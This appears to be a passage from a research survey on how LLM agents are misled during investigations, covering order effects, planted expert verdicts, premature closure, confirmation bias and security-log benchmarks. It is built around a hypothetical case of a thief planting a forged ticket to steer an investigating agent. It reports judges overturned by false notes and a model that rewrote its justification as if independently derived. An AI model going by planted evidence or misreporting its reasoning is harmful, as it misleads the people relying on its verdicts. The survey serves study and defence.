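Distractor experiments show part of what ambiguity-increasing deception could do to an agent. One predicted effect was that the agent would take longer and cost more. In one set of the Bangla problems, distractors raised the output of Qwen3-8B from about 2,070 to 3,660 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem. Lee and colleagues also found that adding hard negatives, up to ten, steadily raised the entropy of the models' output. They measured entropy over the next word rather than over explanations of a case, so the result does not show how undecided the models were between possible answers.

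These experiments probably understate the harm from ambiguity-increasing deception, because it gives some support to several explanations, while a distractor supports none. Most of the tests also required an answer, so they don't measure how often a confused agent would pass a case to a human.

Tests that add irrelevant material cannot measure deception, because that material does not favour any particular wrong answer. Suppose that an agent investigates a theft 100 times, choosing between four explanations, and gets 30 verdicts wrong. If irrelevant records caused the errors, there is no reason to expect them to favour one false explanation. If the cause was a planted ticket that attributed the events to a backup, most of the wrong verdicts would blame the backup. Accuracy is 70% either way, so researchers need to record which wrong answer the agent gave.

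The remedy also depends on whether the errors all point the same way. When Shi and colleagues sampled twenty answers to each arithmetic problem, at least one was correct in up to 99.7% of cases, and a majority vote improved accuracy. Voting helped much less against the selected posts about Twitter rumours, which pushed every run towards the same conclusion. Likewise, the evidence in MisBelief supported its false claims, so the finding that reasoning made Qwen-turbo more willing to believe them is not about distraction.

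Some published distractors can mislead a model as well as distract it. Lee and colleagues removed texts that helped a model find the answer, but a text that resembles the question may still suggest a plausible wrong answer. Sun and colleagues explicitly allowed details that could lead to a wrong answer. Misleading evidence may therefore cause part of the damage in these two studies.

A model that ignores distractors can still mishandle conflicting evidence. In experiments by Islam and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules. The researchers then added a statement that contradicted one step of the chain and counted "indeterminate" as the correct answer. Mistral gave that answer once in 320 trials and Gemma never did. The prompt did not explain that "indeterminate" was the right label for a contradiction, so the models may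 have failed some trials because they misunderstood the labels.

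## Order of evidence and prior verdicts

Whether an agent reads the maintenance ticket before or after the badge log should not change its verdict, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. People's judgments, however, can depend on order. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 when the same numbers were written in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. They called this influence of an early figure on the final judgment anchoring. It is one kind of order effect, a change in a conclusion caused only by the order of the material.

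### The same search results in a different order

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested order effects in agents that choose what to read. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each a collection of 19 to 29 short documents, and gave ten models a search tool and a tool for opening documents. Each comparison used up to 200 worlds.

In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents correctly name Ines Ashdown, two name Maren Morrow, and fifteen are irrelevant. The first page of search results always lists one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. The researchers ran each question twice, swapping only the positions of the two candidates' documents.

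Putting the wrong candidate's document first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In a second test, the models had no search tool and received all five relevant documents in the prompt. The choice of first document then had a detected effect in only one model, Qwen3-Next.

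| Model | Rise in wrong answers when searching (points) | Rise with all evidence supplied (points) | Refused to choose when searching | Gave the wrong answer despite opening the right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% |
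| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 12% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% |

The last column covers only trials with the wrong document first.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) supports the result for supplied evidence. It describes a test that placed the same piece of evidence at four positions among neutral items. Changing the position shifted models' stated probabilities only slightly.

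However, the two conditions in Xiao and Yu's study differ in more than the need to search. The agents had only three tool calls, so after one search they could open two documents, typically one for each candidate. When everything was supplied, they had three documents for one candidate and two for the other. One document for each gives no reason to prefer either candidate, so refusing to choose was often sensible. But agents that did choose should not have based their choice on which document came first.

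Refusals also make the effect look smaller, because Xiao and Yu counted them as not adopting the wrong answer. GLM-5 has the smallest effect in the table, but with the wrong document first it answered in only about 9% of trials, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. It also refused in most trials when given all the evidence, so its score of zero there does not mean it usually found the right answer.

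### Unread evidence and evidence that did not help

The last column of the table separates errors made without opening the right document from errors made after opening it. Opus 5 opened the right document in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those. More reading might therefore help Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened both documents and followed the first.

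This comparison is only descriptive, because the agents chose which documents to open, and the trials in which they opened a document may differ in other ways. The search results also included nine-word previews, which often gave a candidate's first name, so an agent could have had a good idea of what a document contained without opening it.

The documents were tiny, with a median length of 17 or 18 words, and an investigator would normally have more than three calls. But a larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) allowed agents up to 100 rounds of tool use in invented collections of thousands of articles. Adding one false article at the top of the first search results reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. GPT-5 made an average of 6.6 tool calls with the false article and 6.5 without it, so it hardly searched any further when sources conflicted.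 A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

Shah and Ozgur did not test their added article at lower positions, so their result combines the effect of a convincing falsehood with the effect of its rank. Xiao and Yu isolate the effect of order, but with small budgets and simple documents. Neither study reproduces a security investigation, where a search may list records by time instead of relevance. The agent will still read some record first, and in the finance case that could easily be the ticket, because it names the same computer as the alert.

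### Inherited work and suggested answers

Agents often start with more than a question, such as a half-finished case or an analyst's existing theory. Xiao and Yu tested both situations.

For the first, the researchers placed ten search steps in the agent's history. One question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded, and the steps investigated a member of the organising committee who had no connection with the answer. A control history had the same number of steps and almost the same length but covered irrelevant documents. The agents then had 12 calls of their own, and the researchers recorded whether any search turned to the line of inquiry that could lead to the answer.

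Eight of the nine models tested switched trails less often after the dead-end history than after the neutral one. In seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead end. The researchers measured only whether the models switched, so these figures do not show how many final answers were wrong.

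In a separate comparison, describing the work as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's made no detected difference. The content of the work apparently mattered more than who had done it, so an agent that takes over a case could repeat its predecessor's mistake despite having no stake in it. These results may therefore not fit what psychologists call sunk cost, which is persisting with a failing course because of the effort already put into it.

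In another version, the agents did the early work themselves, but the first five searches favoured the dead end. Opus 5 continued to a sixth search in 99.5% of trials and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Agents that continued usually found the productive trail.

Xiao and Yu tested the effect of an existing theory by having the user name the wrong person as the likely answer and ask the agent to check. Each world contained three documents for the correct candidate, all first-hand records from the time, and three for the other candidate, all written later. The suggestion lowered accuracy in six of nine models, by 15.2 to 43.5 points. It had no detected effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

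The six models went wrong at different stages:

- **Searching.** GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned at least one document for the correct candidate in 76% of trials without the suggestion and 20.5% with it. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed a similar pattern.
- **Opening.** Qwen3-Next still found such documents in 66% of trials, down from 75.5%, but the share of trials in which it opened one fell from 58% to 25.5%.
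- **Weighing.** MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 usually opened the opposing evidence. In the trials where they did, they still gave the suggested answer 45%, 25% and 18% of the time.

The first pattern can occur without any preference for the suggested answer, because the search tool matched keywords and a query that included the suggested name returned documents about that person. The same could happen in the finance case if an agent reads the ticket and then searches for "finance backup". The search would return the job and the chat message but miss the badge log, which does not mention a backup.

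Some deference to the user is also reasonable, because users often know something about their own question. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. But the user had expressed doubt and asked the model to check, and Luna mostly searched for evidence on one side. Opening more of the opposing evidence would not be enough for every model. When instructed to look for it, MiniMax opened more of it but became less accurate.

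### A false note that an expert has already decided

A planted artifact may contain a verdict as well as facts. The ticket in the finance case might say that a security specialist had already reviewed the transfer and found it harmless. The agent could check that claim against the other records.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested such claims on agents that judge other agents' work. Each judge read the full record of a task, used its own tools to inspect the resulting files, databases or web pages, and decided whether the task had succeeded. An automatic check supplied the true result. The researchers ran each case three times without a note and three times with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the case and confidently reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. They took the majority verdict from each set of three runs.

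Across all five sets of tasks, the note overturned 38% of Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Sonnet 4.6's. The rate for a single judge on a single set ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest figure comes from only 47 cases. Sonnet 4.6 had carried out the tasks in two of the sets, so its low rate may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

A careful judge would give an expert's opinion some weight before checking anything, but much less after checking the same facts directly. In one case, an agent was asked to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted 200 new rows, checked their identifiers and compared individual records with the source. It passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When the judge was also given a note saying that an expert thought the work had failed, it made similar checks and wrote that they indicated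 success. It still failed the work, with a confidence of 0.70, and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

The supposed expert's note always contradicted the judge. Since the judges were right about three quarters of the time, the notes were wrong about that often. The experiment therefore measures the damage a false note can do, not the average effect of notes from real experts. The correct notes led the judges to fix many of their mistakes.

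Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give a simple condition for whether such changes of mind improve accuracy overall. For yes-or-no questions, they do so only if:

share of wrong answers changed ÷ share of right answers changed > initial accuracy ÷ initial error rate

A model that is right 90% of the time improves its accuracy by revising its answers only if it is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, then out of 100 answers it corrects 2 and spoils 9.

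In the counts from Brown and colleagues, two judges with similar initial accuracy fared differently. Sonnet 4.6 changed 33% of its wrong verdicts and 11% of its right ones, a ratio of 3.1, just above the 3.0 it needed to keep its accuracy from falling. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 75.1%. Opus 4.7 changed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.7, well below the 3.2 it needed. Its accuracy fell from 76.3%, the highest of the four judges, to 62.3%.

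In Tang and Lin's experiment, another assistant gave the opposite answer without reasons. When it was introduced as a specialist, five models lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy on 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the other assistant was called a specialist and 10.0% when it was anonymous. Most of these models are old. In a smaller test that included newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 met the condition.

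### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues compared each judge's work with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes into three types.

- **Over-trust.** The judge investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the correct conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. The database case is an example.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right. In one case, an agent should have analysed a database of about 300,000 employees but had invented a table of 12. Without the note, the judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100. With a note that the work was complete, it skipped that count and gave a score of 95.
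- **Hallucination.** The judge invented a fact or a requirement to justify the change. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files correctly, then failed the work because it supposed that a checker would look in a different folder.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful changes by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6. The two open-weight judges made more errors of the other types. These errors resemble the ones in Xiao and Yu's search experiments. A judge that under-investigates does not read the decisive evidence, whereas over-trust continues even after the judge has read it.

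Three models did the sorting, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, so the percentages depend on their judgment. As a check, three people independently labelled 97 changes. By majority, they classified 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models also found over-trust to be the most common type, but they reported hallucination almost three times as often as the people did.

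Over-trust also covers cases less clear than the database one. In a web research task, an agent had called a museum's instrument a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge found this out both with and without the note. It accepted the agent's label in two of three runs without the note, but rejected it in all three with the note. The note led the judge to read a borderline fact more harshly, which is not quite the same as reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it.

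In runs with more steps, the Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often and the open-weight judges changed them less often. The correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in absolute value. Difficult cases may have caused both the extra steps and the changed verdicts, so the correlations do not show that longer investigation made the Claude judges more suggestible.

The judge in the database case admitted that it was deferring, but a reviewer can't count on a model to do so. In a pricing experiment from Cohen and Hage-Youssef's *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Claude Haiku 4.5 often dropped its own recommendation after a single follow-up question that repeated someone else's price. It then rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its answer more cautiously.

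### The wording and position of a prior verdict

To find out what made the note effective, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven or nine kinds of error and records of failed tasks. They measured the share of previously unmarked kinds that it marked after reading a note. If it had left five kinds unmarked and then marked two of them, the effect was 40%.

Notes that asserted the errors were present had an effect of 46% to 65%, compared with 22% to 24% for notes that reported possible errors and asked the judge to verify them. False statements affected the judge more than requests to check did, which makes it harder to explain the result as obedience to instructions.

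Confidence and authority also mattered. The effect was 62% with the word "definitely" and 22% with "possibly". It was 80% with a domain expert as the claim's source, 62% with no particular source, and 38% with another language model. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports a similar preference for human experts over friends and other models. In the pass-or-fail test, even a remark from somebody who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert.

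The researchers then kept the strongest wording and changed its position. The effect was 77% when the note was in the system prompt, where an operator gives a model its standing instructions, and 66% when it was at the end of the user's message. The effect was 43% when the note appeared inside the record under review, as one of the other agent's own turns. Scattering the note over five or 25 turns did not increase the effect.

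A verdict placed inside the record is the closest to planted evidence, because a thief may be able to write in the tickets and logs that an investigator reads, but normally can't write the investigator's instructions or the analyst's messages. Some deference to the system prompt is justified, since a model has good reason to trust its operator more than a statement in the material it is examining. A verdict in the other agent's own turns comes from the party under review and deserves much less weight. Sonnet 4.6 discounted it, but not enough.

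The match with the finance case is still imperfect, because an agent would receive a ticket as a search result, not as a turn in a conversation. The placement test also covered only one model, and its notes claimed more faults, while a thief wants the agent to find none. In the pass-or-fail test, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success on four of the five task sets. On file tasks, the rates were 50% and 18%. On the fifth set, which consisted of software repairs, false claims of failure had the lower rate, 21% against 36%. A ticket that declares a transfer harmless may therefore be less persuasive than the headline figure suggests.

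In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model decide refund and claim requests under written rules, with a lookup tool that returned three similar past cases and their recorded decisions. In one request, a customer had played a game for three hours, over the two-hour limit, but an update had removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six runs when the three past decisions were denials, and in all six when the researchers changed those decisions to approvals and left the facts of the past cases the same.

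Across 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions in past cases from denial to approval raised approvals by 41.7 points in DeepSeek and 32.7 in GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers had chosen requests that were hard for DeepSeek to decide, and following past decisions is a sensible way to settle a close case if those decisions are sound. The effect was also larger when the past cases closely resembled the request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, it was 43 points when they were near-copies of the request and 9 when they were near-copies of a different one.

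An agent that looks up earlier alerts could be misled in the same way without any false record. Suppose analysts had correctly closed a dozen alerts about the company's real backups. An agent investigating a theft that looks like one of those backups would find a dozen correct verdicts of "harmless", none of them about the transfer at 2:10.

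## Early commitment and errors that build on one another

An agent that reads the maintenance ticket first already has an explanation for the transfer when it looks at the other evidence. It can then go wrong in four ways, which people often fail to distinguish.

| Failure | What the agent does in the finance case |
|---|---|
| Early commitment | Closes the alert after reading the ticket and never opens the badge log |
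| One-sided testing | Keeps searching, but only for more signs of a backup |
| Refusal to revise | Reads that the engineer was outside the building and keeps its verdict anyway |
| Snowballing | Notes that the outside address must belong to the backup provider, then clears a second transfer because it went to the same address |

Early commitment is premature closure if the agent has not yet considered enough evidence. Confirmation bias can affect both the search for evidence and the weight an agent gives it, so the term can mean either one-sided testing or a refusal to revise. More reading helps an agent that stops too soon, but not one that disregards what it reads, as some agents did when Xiao and Yu gave them a wrong suggestion.

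### Building on an earlier mistake

The term "snowballing" comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer without intermediate steps, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. Each model began more than 95% of its responses with "yes" or "no" and then had to justify an answer it had not worked out. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

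GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when shown them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The correct answer to these checks was always no, so a model that tended to answer no would also have scored well. Reasoning step by step before answering made both models much more accurate. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, about 95% of the time its reasoning included a step that GPT-4 could recognise as false when shown that step alone.

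Reasoning models don't have to commit to an answer in their first word, and later work suggests that they also cope better with past errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one of the words and added its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They then scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new error. Models without reasoning made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and the larger ones were no less affected. Errors in the history did not affect recent reasoning models.

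However, the task made recovery easy because the list of numbers stayed in the prompt and was always correct, so a model could do each addition properly whatever it had written before. An agent that has noted "the address belongs to the backup provider" may have no such reliable record to check. Recovery also seems harder in ordinary conversation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn did not recover.

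*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write research reports. As a GPT-4o agent worked, it collected evidence that invalidated 31.7% of the conclusions it had already accepted. The figure was 24.0% when the agent started from the most plausible of five competing beliefs and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. When the researchers put a claim and some support for it into the agent's initial evidence, the agent adopted the claim without independent support in 56% of runs.

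This measure misses the worst cases of premature closure. An agent that stopped searching as soon as it reached a conclusion would collect no contrary evidence, so it would score zero.

To limit the damage, Abaskohi and colleagues added a check before each conclusion and a record of which later claims depend on it, so that the agent can withdraw the conclusion and those claims together. The share of invalidated conclusions fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. In the finance case, an agent with such a record would drop its note about the outside address once it learned that the ticket was forged.

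### Testing only the favoured explanation

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule. They had run 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for each test that fitted it, while the others had run 0.24.

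In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for language models. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the rule. The paper reports results for eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with and without reasoning.

In a sample game from the paper, the starting example is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4, is told that these numbers fit the hidden rule, and repeats its guess. It then tests 4, 6, 6, with the same result. The table compares the model's first test with two others it could have tried.

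| Test | If the second and third must be equal | If all three must be even | Separates the two rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | Fits | Fits | No |
| 2, 4, 6 | Does not fit | Fits | Yes |
| 3, 5, 5 | Fits | Does not fit | Yes |

The result of the model's test was equally likely under both rules, so the model could not use it to tell which was right. A search for "finance backup" has much the same problem, because it would return the same records whether the backup was real or faked.

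The last row shows that a test can fit the guess and still expose it as wrong. The psychologists Klayman and Ha raised this objection to Wason's measure. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes such tests less common. But several of the sixteen rules in their test set are narrow, including one that requires all three numbers to be cubes, so the paper's ratio of contradicting to fitting tests is only a rough measure of bias.

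All eleven models had a ratio below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, and they found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, and prompts that encouraged opposing tests usually raised the ratio. But one-sided testing cannot explain all the failures. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B succeeded more often (41% against 33%) although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The scoring was also lenient, because a game counted as solved if any of the 45 guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned that guess.

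*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that psychologists developed for children. Some objects are "blickets", which switch on a machine's light. Depending on the rule, the light comes on when any blicket is on the machine or only when all of them are. The model moves objects on and off the machine and then identifies the blickets.

With eight objects and two rules, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The light is either on or off, so no observation is guaranteed to rule out more than half of them. A program that always made the most informative move solved every game. The models did worse, especially when all the blickets had to be present. At times, some models eliminated possibilities more slowly than random moves would have.

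Poor tests were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models the program's observations, every model improved under the harder rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score.

In a version of the task that psychologists had already run with people, participants first saw evidence suggesting that the machine worked only when all the blickets were present. They then interpreted ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds applied what they had learned, whereas adults tended to assume that one blicket was enough. The models' answers resembled the adults'. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models picked up this preference from text written by adults, though the comparison cannot show where it came from. An agent with a similar preference for familiar explanations might favour routine maintenance even after the evidence had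 begun to support a different explanation.

### Keeping a conclusion despite contrary evidence

It is hard to show that a model is refusing to revise its conclusion, because it may have good reason to keep it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a research agent that assigned a probability to each of its hypotheses before testing them. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have resisted contrary results, or those hypotheses may have been right.

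*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that agents in simulated environments kept beliefs that contradicted what they had just observed. An agent can also persist in a course of action without defending any belief. In *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), search agents opened pages whose summaries already showed that the query had failed, apparently because they were continuing their previous action.

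A cleaner test would give all the evidence to a fresh copy of the model that had not yet reached a conclusion. If the copy output "theft" while the original still output "backup", the original's earlier conclusion would be the likely cause of the difference.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Another way to look for early commitment is to run an agent several times and see when the runs start to resemble one another. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that require searching for information. They recorded the model's internal state at the fourth step of each run, as a list of 8,192 numbers, and measured how similar the states were across runs. When the states were more similar, the runs varied less in total number of steps (correlation −0.35). The researchers found the same pattern in two other models.

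Much of this link arose because runs that had retrieved similar text also behaved similarly. The overlap in retrieved text predicted the variation better than the internal states did (−0.63). After the researchers controlled for this overlap, the correlation with internal states nearly disappeared. On the harder half of the questions, there was no correlation even before they did so (−0.02).

The states were also about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on questions it usually got right, so similar states did not mean correct answers. The model failed 23 of the 100 questions in all ten runs, but this count relied on strict matching of the answer text, which put average accuracy at about 70%. In a follow-up experiment with more lenient scoring, on 100 questions from the same collection, the standard agent was right 92% of the time. Some of the 23 failures may therefore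 have been correct answers in different words, which would weaken the comparison between right and wrong answers.

The follow-up shows more clearly that an agent can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. An instruction to commit to one strategy reduced the variation between runs by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, but did not detectably improve the agent's accuracy.

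Agreement between runs therefore does not validate a finding, as the majority votes on Twitter rumours already suggested. Suppose that an agent calls the transfer a backup in 95% of benign cases and 60% of thefts, and that all its runs on a given case agree because they read the same records. A verdict of "backup" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, whether it comes from one run or from ten. Starting from even odds, the probability of a benign explanation is 61% in both cases. Treating the ten runs as independent would wrongly give 99%.

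### Premature closure in medicine

Doctors have long recognised premature closure as a cause of diagnostic error, and medical researchers have measured it in language models more directly than anyone else.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 multiple-choice questions in MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams. The instructions allowed models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The researchers also used 861 realistic health questions from the HealthBench benchmark and 191 queries that doctors wrote to push models into unsafe answers. In these two sets, they counted a response as premature closure if it gave specific guidance when the model should have asked for more information, referred the patient to urgent care or declined.

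| Model | Chose an answer with the correct option removed | Premature closure on health questions | Premature closure on adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 34% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 21% | 74% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 24% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 45% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 25% | 59% |

Claude did worst on the altered exam questions and best on the adversarial queries, so the tests evidently measure different habits. The altered questions measure whether a model notices that none of the available answers fits, not how soon it stops reading, since it is given the whole question. An investigator also needs this ability, because the true explanation may be missing from the list under consideration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and grading reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty, which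 may explain the high rates.

On the health questions, the five models settled on an answer too early 73% to 96% of the time when a question lacked important information but showed no obvious sign of danger. When the missing information came with signs of urgency, they did so 5% to 36% of the time. Language models did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. This result matters more for misleading evidence because the models were least careful with cases that looked routine, and a thief can make a theft look routine by faking a backup.

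Unlike the altered exam questions, the OncoRounds test in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) lets models request more information. It has 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each split into three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. A model requests one item at a time, such as a scan or a blood count, and decides when to give its diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan.

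The 32 models averaged 67% on diagnosis, 59% on treatment and 44% on alternative diagnoses. Every model scored lowest on alternative diagnoses, which are also the most subjective part to score because experts disagree about which ones belong on the list. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last, often answering without looking at genetic results that affect treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

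Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully correct in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate at which correct ones survived, but by their own counts 49% of correct diagnoses survived. The later rounds also required more detail, and many models named the right broad disease throughout but failed to specify its subtype. These figures therefore overstate how often a model kept a wrong explanation.

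The written reasoning did little to reveal errors, because each piece could look sound even when the model had not requested the result that mattered. Where full reasoning was available, 91% of it passed a standard threshold for good clinical reasoning, and a reviewing model marked errors such as anchoring or premature closure in only 9%.

### Measuring how soon a model settles

Committing to an answer early can do little harm when a model has the whole problem from the start. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models given such problems often switch abruptly to a stable answer well before they finish writing. Stopping them at that point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. But an agent that has to look up its evidence may leave decisive records unread if it settles early.

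To say that a model settled too early, researchers need to know when the evidence became sufficient. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) used experts' judgments of that point in psychiatric cases. Models made most diagnoses before that point when the prompt did not mention abstaining. With a prompt that mentioned abstaining, they made more diagnoses at the right time but also missed many altogether.

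In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), eleven models received 1,035 cases piece by piece and gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. Striking findings such as laboratory results prompted early answers even when the models had instructions to wait. The maintenance ticket might have the same effect on an agent.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested whether seeing more evidence would correct wrong diagnoses that models had given too early. When shown the evidence up to the point where there was enough for a diagnosis, the models ranked the correct one first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. Early stopping therefore caused many of the errors, but in the remaining cases the models failed even with enough evidence.

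Searches can also go unfinished for other reasons. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of organising a web search agent on very difficult questions. One mainly stopped too early, another reached the model's input limit, and the third used up its allowance of tool calls.

A direct test in the finance case could work as follows:

1. After each record, the researchers copy the agent, ask the copy for a verdict and discard it. The agent itself never has to state an early answer that it might later defend.
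2. They note how many records the agent had read when its verdict stopped changing, and how many it had read when it closed the case.
3. They list the records it left unread and show them to another copy, to see whether the verdict changes.
4. They repeat the case without the planted records.

Suppose the agent reads ten records, and its verdict is "backup" from the second one onwards. It never opens the account history, which shows that someone used a stolen password to create the ticket. If a copy of the agent changes its verdict after reading the account history, the agent's search failed. If the copy keeps its verdict, more reading probably would not have helped the agent. If the agent settles on a verdict much later when rerun without the planted ticket, the ticket caused the early commitment.

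Such a test would still need human participants to show whether models settle on an answer sooner than people do. Braitsch and colleagues liken their models' errors to those of inexperienced doctors, but they did not give doctors the same test.

The number of records is also a poor measure of how careful an agent was. In the blicket games, agents that took more steps before stopping were less accurate on average, while those whose steps ruled out more possibilities were more accurate.

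## Tests and incidents in security and forensic work

Models misjudge many security logs that contain no planted evidence, so we need to know their ordinary error rate before attributing mistakes to deception.

### Errors with nothing planted

Models miss most malicious events when they search logs without guidance. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, built from recordings of real attack procedures, and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of them on average, and no run found them all. It may have missed a smaller share of the attacks themselves, because one attack leaves many events and an analyst may need only a few to recognise it. The models had no alert to start from, unlike the agent in the finance case.

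*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios with logs of attacks and harmless activity on Windows and Linux machines. In one task, a model reads the logs around an alert and decides whether the alert is real. The researchers split the logs into 400-line chunks and collected a verdict on each. The table combines results from their own recordings and an older public dataset.

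| Model | Attack scenarios detected | Harmless chunks flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 166 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 12 of 166 (7%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 24 of 166 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 133 of 166 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 134 of 166 (81%) |

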